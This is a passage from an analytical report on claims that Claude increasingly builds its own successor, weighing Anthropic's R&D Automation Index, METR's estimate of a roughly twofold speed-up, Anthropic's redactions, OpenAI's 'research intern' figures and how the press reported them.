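Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data in a post on X that Mowshowitz quotes. He projected that Claude would lead research inside the company by the middle of 2027 and that "near full automation" was plausible by the end of that year. The second date roughly matches the straight-line projection, which reaches about 95% that December. An S-curve heading for 100% would have reached that level in the spring.

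Todd adds that the result agrees with other methods. This supports the result somewhat, though how much depends on whether the methods use different evidence. A bigger problem is that "near full automation" is ambiguous. The index can in principle be extended to a point where Claude leads nearly every task, but not to one where people are no longer needed, because the share of fully autonomous work was zero.

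Mowshowitz goes further and writes that a "naive extrapolation", as he rightly calls it, puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. He draws mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, but that estimate doesn't measure who does the work. He also says that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

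In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions extrapolated charts. He focuses mainly on the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Forecasters extend the trend in these horizons, and sometimes estimate the horizons from models' scores on other tests. Naam compares such estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, he finds the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. He says the gap grew between June and October.

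Naam's objection that tests are tidy and real work is messy doesn't apply to Anthropic's index, which already comes from real work. The ratios need some caution, though, because a company's record of its staff's tasks and a set of test problems are not samples of the same thing. The rest of the objection does apply, because OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing but much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The trend was a poor guide to the next four months of work inside a lab, and a trend drawn from two or three values of Anthropic's index could fail in the same way.

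### What 100% would mean

If the line in the X post is right, then in February 2028 Claude would lead every task in the basket. People would still set and approve all of those tasks, because the chart only goes up to the top of AL4, and there is another level above that.

Applying the same method to that higher level shows how limited it is. The share at AL5 was zero in August and presumably zero in February, so a straight line through those points stays at zero forever. Hardly anyone would accept that AL5 will never be reached, and the February 2028 date for the other level has no better foundation.

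On a podcast released on 16 October, the technology investor Ben Horowitz said that for models to keep producing improved successors, they would need lower computing requirements, faster training, stronger capabilities, and gains that continued in later generations. He said that "zero of those four have been met". EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* reported his remarks the next day. His claim seems too strong if it refers to AI development as a whole, given METR's estimate and its researchers' belief, reported by Chan and Huamani, that AI's own help explains much of the speed-up. It is easier to defend if he meant gains that a model achieves by building its successor without human help. The index measures none of the four conditions.

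A chart of AL4 alone could mislead readers about whether Claude's role is growing. If Claude began to repair data pipelines without anyone asking, those tasks would move from AL4 to AL5. The share that Claude "leads" would fall, and readers would think Claude's role was shrinking even though people were no longer needed for part of the work.

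## What outside evidence says about Claude building its successor

A trend line through the R&D Automation Index projects only how much of the work Claude will lead, not how soon new models will arrive or whether people will still be needed to build them. The best outside evidence on those last two questions comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic around the time of the September post.

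### Share, speed and autonomy

The phrase "building its own successor" merges three things: the share of tasks Claude leads, the speed-up (how much faster AI models improve than they used to), and autonomy (how far the work can go without people). Each can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose building a new model takes 100 one-day tasks, which staff do one after another. Claude leads 26, collaborates on 64 and hardly affects the other 10, roughly the proportions at Anthropic in August. The time saved then depends on things the index doesn't record.

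| Effect of Claude's help | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks it leads take as long as before | 100 | None |
| The tasks it leads take no time; nothing else changes | 74 | 1.35 times |
| As above, and collaboration makes the 64 tasks three times as fast | 31 | 3.2 times |
| As above, but the model also needs a 100-day training run that nobody can shorten | 131 instead of 200 | 1.5 times |

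Claude leads 26 of the 100 tasks in every row, but the speed-up ranges from none to more than threefold. If Claude led no tasks but helped people finish each one in half the time, the work would go twice as fast even with the index at zero. Autonomy is the same in all these cases, because a person still starts and approves each task.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published its assessment on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a detailed summary on an AI news site, reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), training compute, headcount and AI usage. They saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast,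 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they did not try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It is unclear whether METR also examined the 26% figure. METR could answer both questions without doing so, so its estimate is better treated as separate evidence than as a check on the index.

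METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR dated models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

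That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first is right, part of the apparent acceleration is only measured scores catching up with the models' true abilities. "About twice as fast" is a reasonable central guess, but the published benchmark data alone do not rule out a much smaller change.

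### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the shares are additive, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain. It is more confident in ruling out another explanation, that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster.

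The dates also show that the speed-up can't be inferred from the index. METR's faster trend starts in October 2025, but Claude still led under 1% of the work in February 2026, so Anthropic's progress seems to have picked up months before Claude led a noticeable share of tasks. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Work that Claude collaborated on but didn't lead may also have helped.

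In informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were exact, models could be improving only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

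1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose each source used to provide half of the progress. Doubling the total would then require methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, as well as time to think of them. In a simple economic model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments stays fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain. A gain of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour.
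3. Better methods get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up in labour might be about tenfold.

Her tenfold estimate is close to the staff's twelvefold one, but the match only weakly supports either, because hers depends on the assumed model and theirs on emoji. The argument does show that a report of researchers working ten times as fast does not mean the next Claude will arrive in a tenth of the time.

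The tenfold figure would also change how to read the 26%. In the example of 100 one-day tasks, a tenfold speed-up would cut the work from 100 days to 10. Claude could save at most 26 days on the tasks it leads, so at least 64 of the 90 days saved would have to come from other tasks, mostly those on which it collaborates. Real tasks vary in length, but if Anthropic's researchers really are working ten times faster, the headlines about the 26% probably left out most of the reason.

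### What METR found about autonomy

METR wrote that AI could not yet contribute to the central stages of training a model in ways that were both "highly significant and fully autonomous". This finding bears most directly on the word "successor". It agrees with Anthropic's September statement that none of the measured work was fully autonomous, but it is narrower, because it does not rule out small autonomous contributions, or larger ones to less important parts of the process.

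METR based this largely on Anthropic's records and staff. The same staff described "signs of life", early indications that significant autonomous contributions could come soon. So METR's assessment supports the claim that AI speeds up the building of the next Claude, but not the claim that Claude already builds it without people. Anthropic's June definition of recursive self-improvement requires building it without people.

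### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster.

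Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. His reason for the redactions is plausible, especially for a company that wants to slow a race. But the redactions leave the public with METR's judgment and the benchmark data, which are the less informative part of the evidence.

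Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have measured much the same thing as the September figure of 6% for safety research, which is still Anthropic's own count.

Karpf had predicted in September that evaluators who worked beside Anthropic's staff would end up applying for jobs there. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing both, but the pressures that worried Karpf are evidently real.

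### The early-warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

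METR disagreed with Anthropic partly over how to round the speed-up from AI. The public version of the August report put it at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

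Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarizes the threshold as met when capabilities advance, or are about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, a company could cross it while people still supervised every task.

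The financial news site Benzinga covered the public version of the risk report a month before the 26% figure appeared. Its article *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Reporters could have used that statement in September to explain what Claude's role meant for the pace of development.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

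OpenAI published its own figures on 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic's post. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

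In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a day. This is OpenAI's most quotable figure, but a careless reader could calculate that agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 days, or about 76%, and conclude that OpenAI has automated three times as much of its research as Anthropic.

That comparison would be meaningless, because OpenAI counts time and Anthropic counts tasks. An agent that repairs a data pipeline in ten minutes from a single instruction completes a whole task by Anthropic's measure but adds only 1/48 of a workday to OpenAI's total. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful adds a full workday to that total. A researcher who runs four agents at once adds four hours of agent time every hour, so OpenAI's ratio can grow without limit, while Anthropic's share can't exceed 100%.

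Both companies borrowed from Epoch AI, which makes their figures look more comparable than they are. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate how much of each task Claude did. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research activities to sort the text its agents produced, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. (A decision takes far fewer words than a program, so this method would show little planning even if agents did quite a lot of it.)

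OpenAI's data on interventions are its closest equivalent to Anthropic's distinction between collaborating and leading. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The fewer the interventions, the more a task resembles one that Claude leads rather than one on which it collaborates. But the data cover only tasks with a known outcome that researchers had chosen to give to agents, so nobody can convert them into a value of Anthropic's index.

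OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had much more compute. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The word "intern" helped OpenAI's coverage because readers know that interns have supervisors. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, therefore conveys the human role without a caveat. It repeats the company's own term, much as Engadget did with "leads" in September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, "not how many researchers those agents can replace". The September stories about Claude would have benefited from a similar explanation.

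### How the press reported METR's findings

The Associated Press, which had covered the 26% in a September story by Kaitlyn Huamani, returned to the subject on the day METR published. Kelvin Chan and Huamani open the new story by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and attribute this to an independent monitoring group.

"Developing twice as quickly" could make readers think that new models now come out twice as often. METR had estimated how fast the models' abilities improve, and that rate can double even if companies release models no more often. The story mentions the limit to "well specified tasks" in its seventh paragraph and the finding that AI cannot yet make major autonomous contributions in its eighteenth. It omits METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and its estimate of 80%, but reports that the team disagreed internally and that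 Anthropic's redactions limited what the team could publish.

Chan and Huamani didn't mention the 26% figure. They said only that, according to Anthropic, Claude is increasingly "helping" to develop newer versions of itself, the same cautious wording the AP had used in September. By leaving out the figure, they avoided wrongly presenting METR's estimate as confirmation of it. But they also didn't explain to readers who remembered the earlier story how a quarter of the tasks related to a doubled pace.

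The AP's first report, in September, quoted only Anthropic. This story improves on it in one important way by including an outside group's assessment and the group's own doubts about it. Chan and Huamani also report METR's criticism that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

As in September, other outlets republished the AP's text under altered headlines. The AP's headline ended with "outside research group says". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) replaces those words with "reportedly", which makes a published assessment sound like a rumour. In India, the Deccan Chronicle ran Chan and Huamani's story with ": Report" at the end of the headline, so readers couldn't tell from the headline that the report came from outside the company.

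The mildest version is in the Altoona Mirror, a Pennsylvania newspaper, where the headline of *Research group* (2026) continues "Anthropic AI development growing". The headline mentions the source but doesn't convey the finding, since a company's development work can grow just because it hires more people.

### The alarmed reading and the cautious one

Mowshowitz considers the situation grim. He notes that a doubled pace puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that METR found no clear bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. The result didn't surprise him, because people inside the labs had been warning of it for some time. If he is right, the headlines about Claude taking over the work were only premature.

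He also reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. METR did see more than it could publish, and its confidence presumably reflects that. But it writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. After seeing all of it, METR still considered 1.3 a realistic possibility.

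Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, takes the more cautious view in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). His short article focuses on the limitations: the redactions, the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the drop to 1.4 with other labs' models, and the doubt about whether gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to more complex work. He still calls the central finding significant. He also asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, a question missing from most of the September headlines.

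Lorica and Mowshowitz accept the same estimate and differ mainly in how much they infer from it. Mowshowitz's fear depends on the acceleration compounding, so that each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did. Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default expectation, but by her own model it could fail. Improvements get harder to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its present pace. If the next few Claude models are only as useful to researchers as the current one, progress will slow again.

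Evidence about bottlenecks would help decide between these outcomes. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the detail behind that finding.
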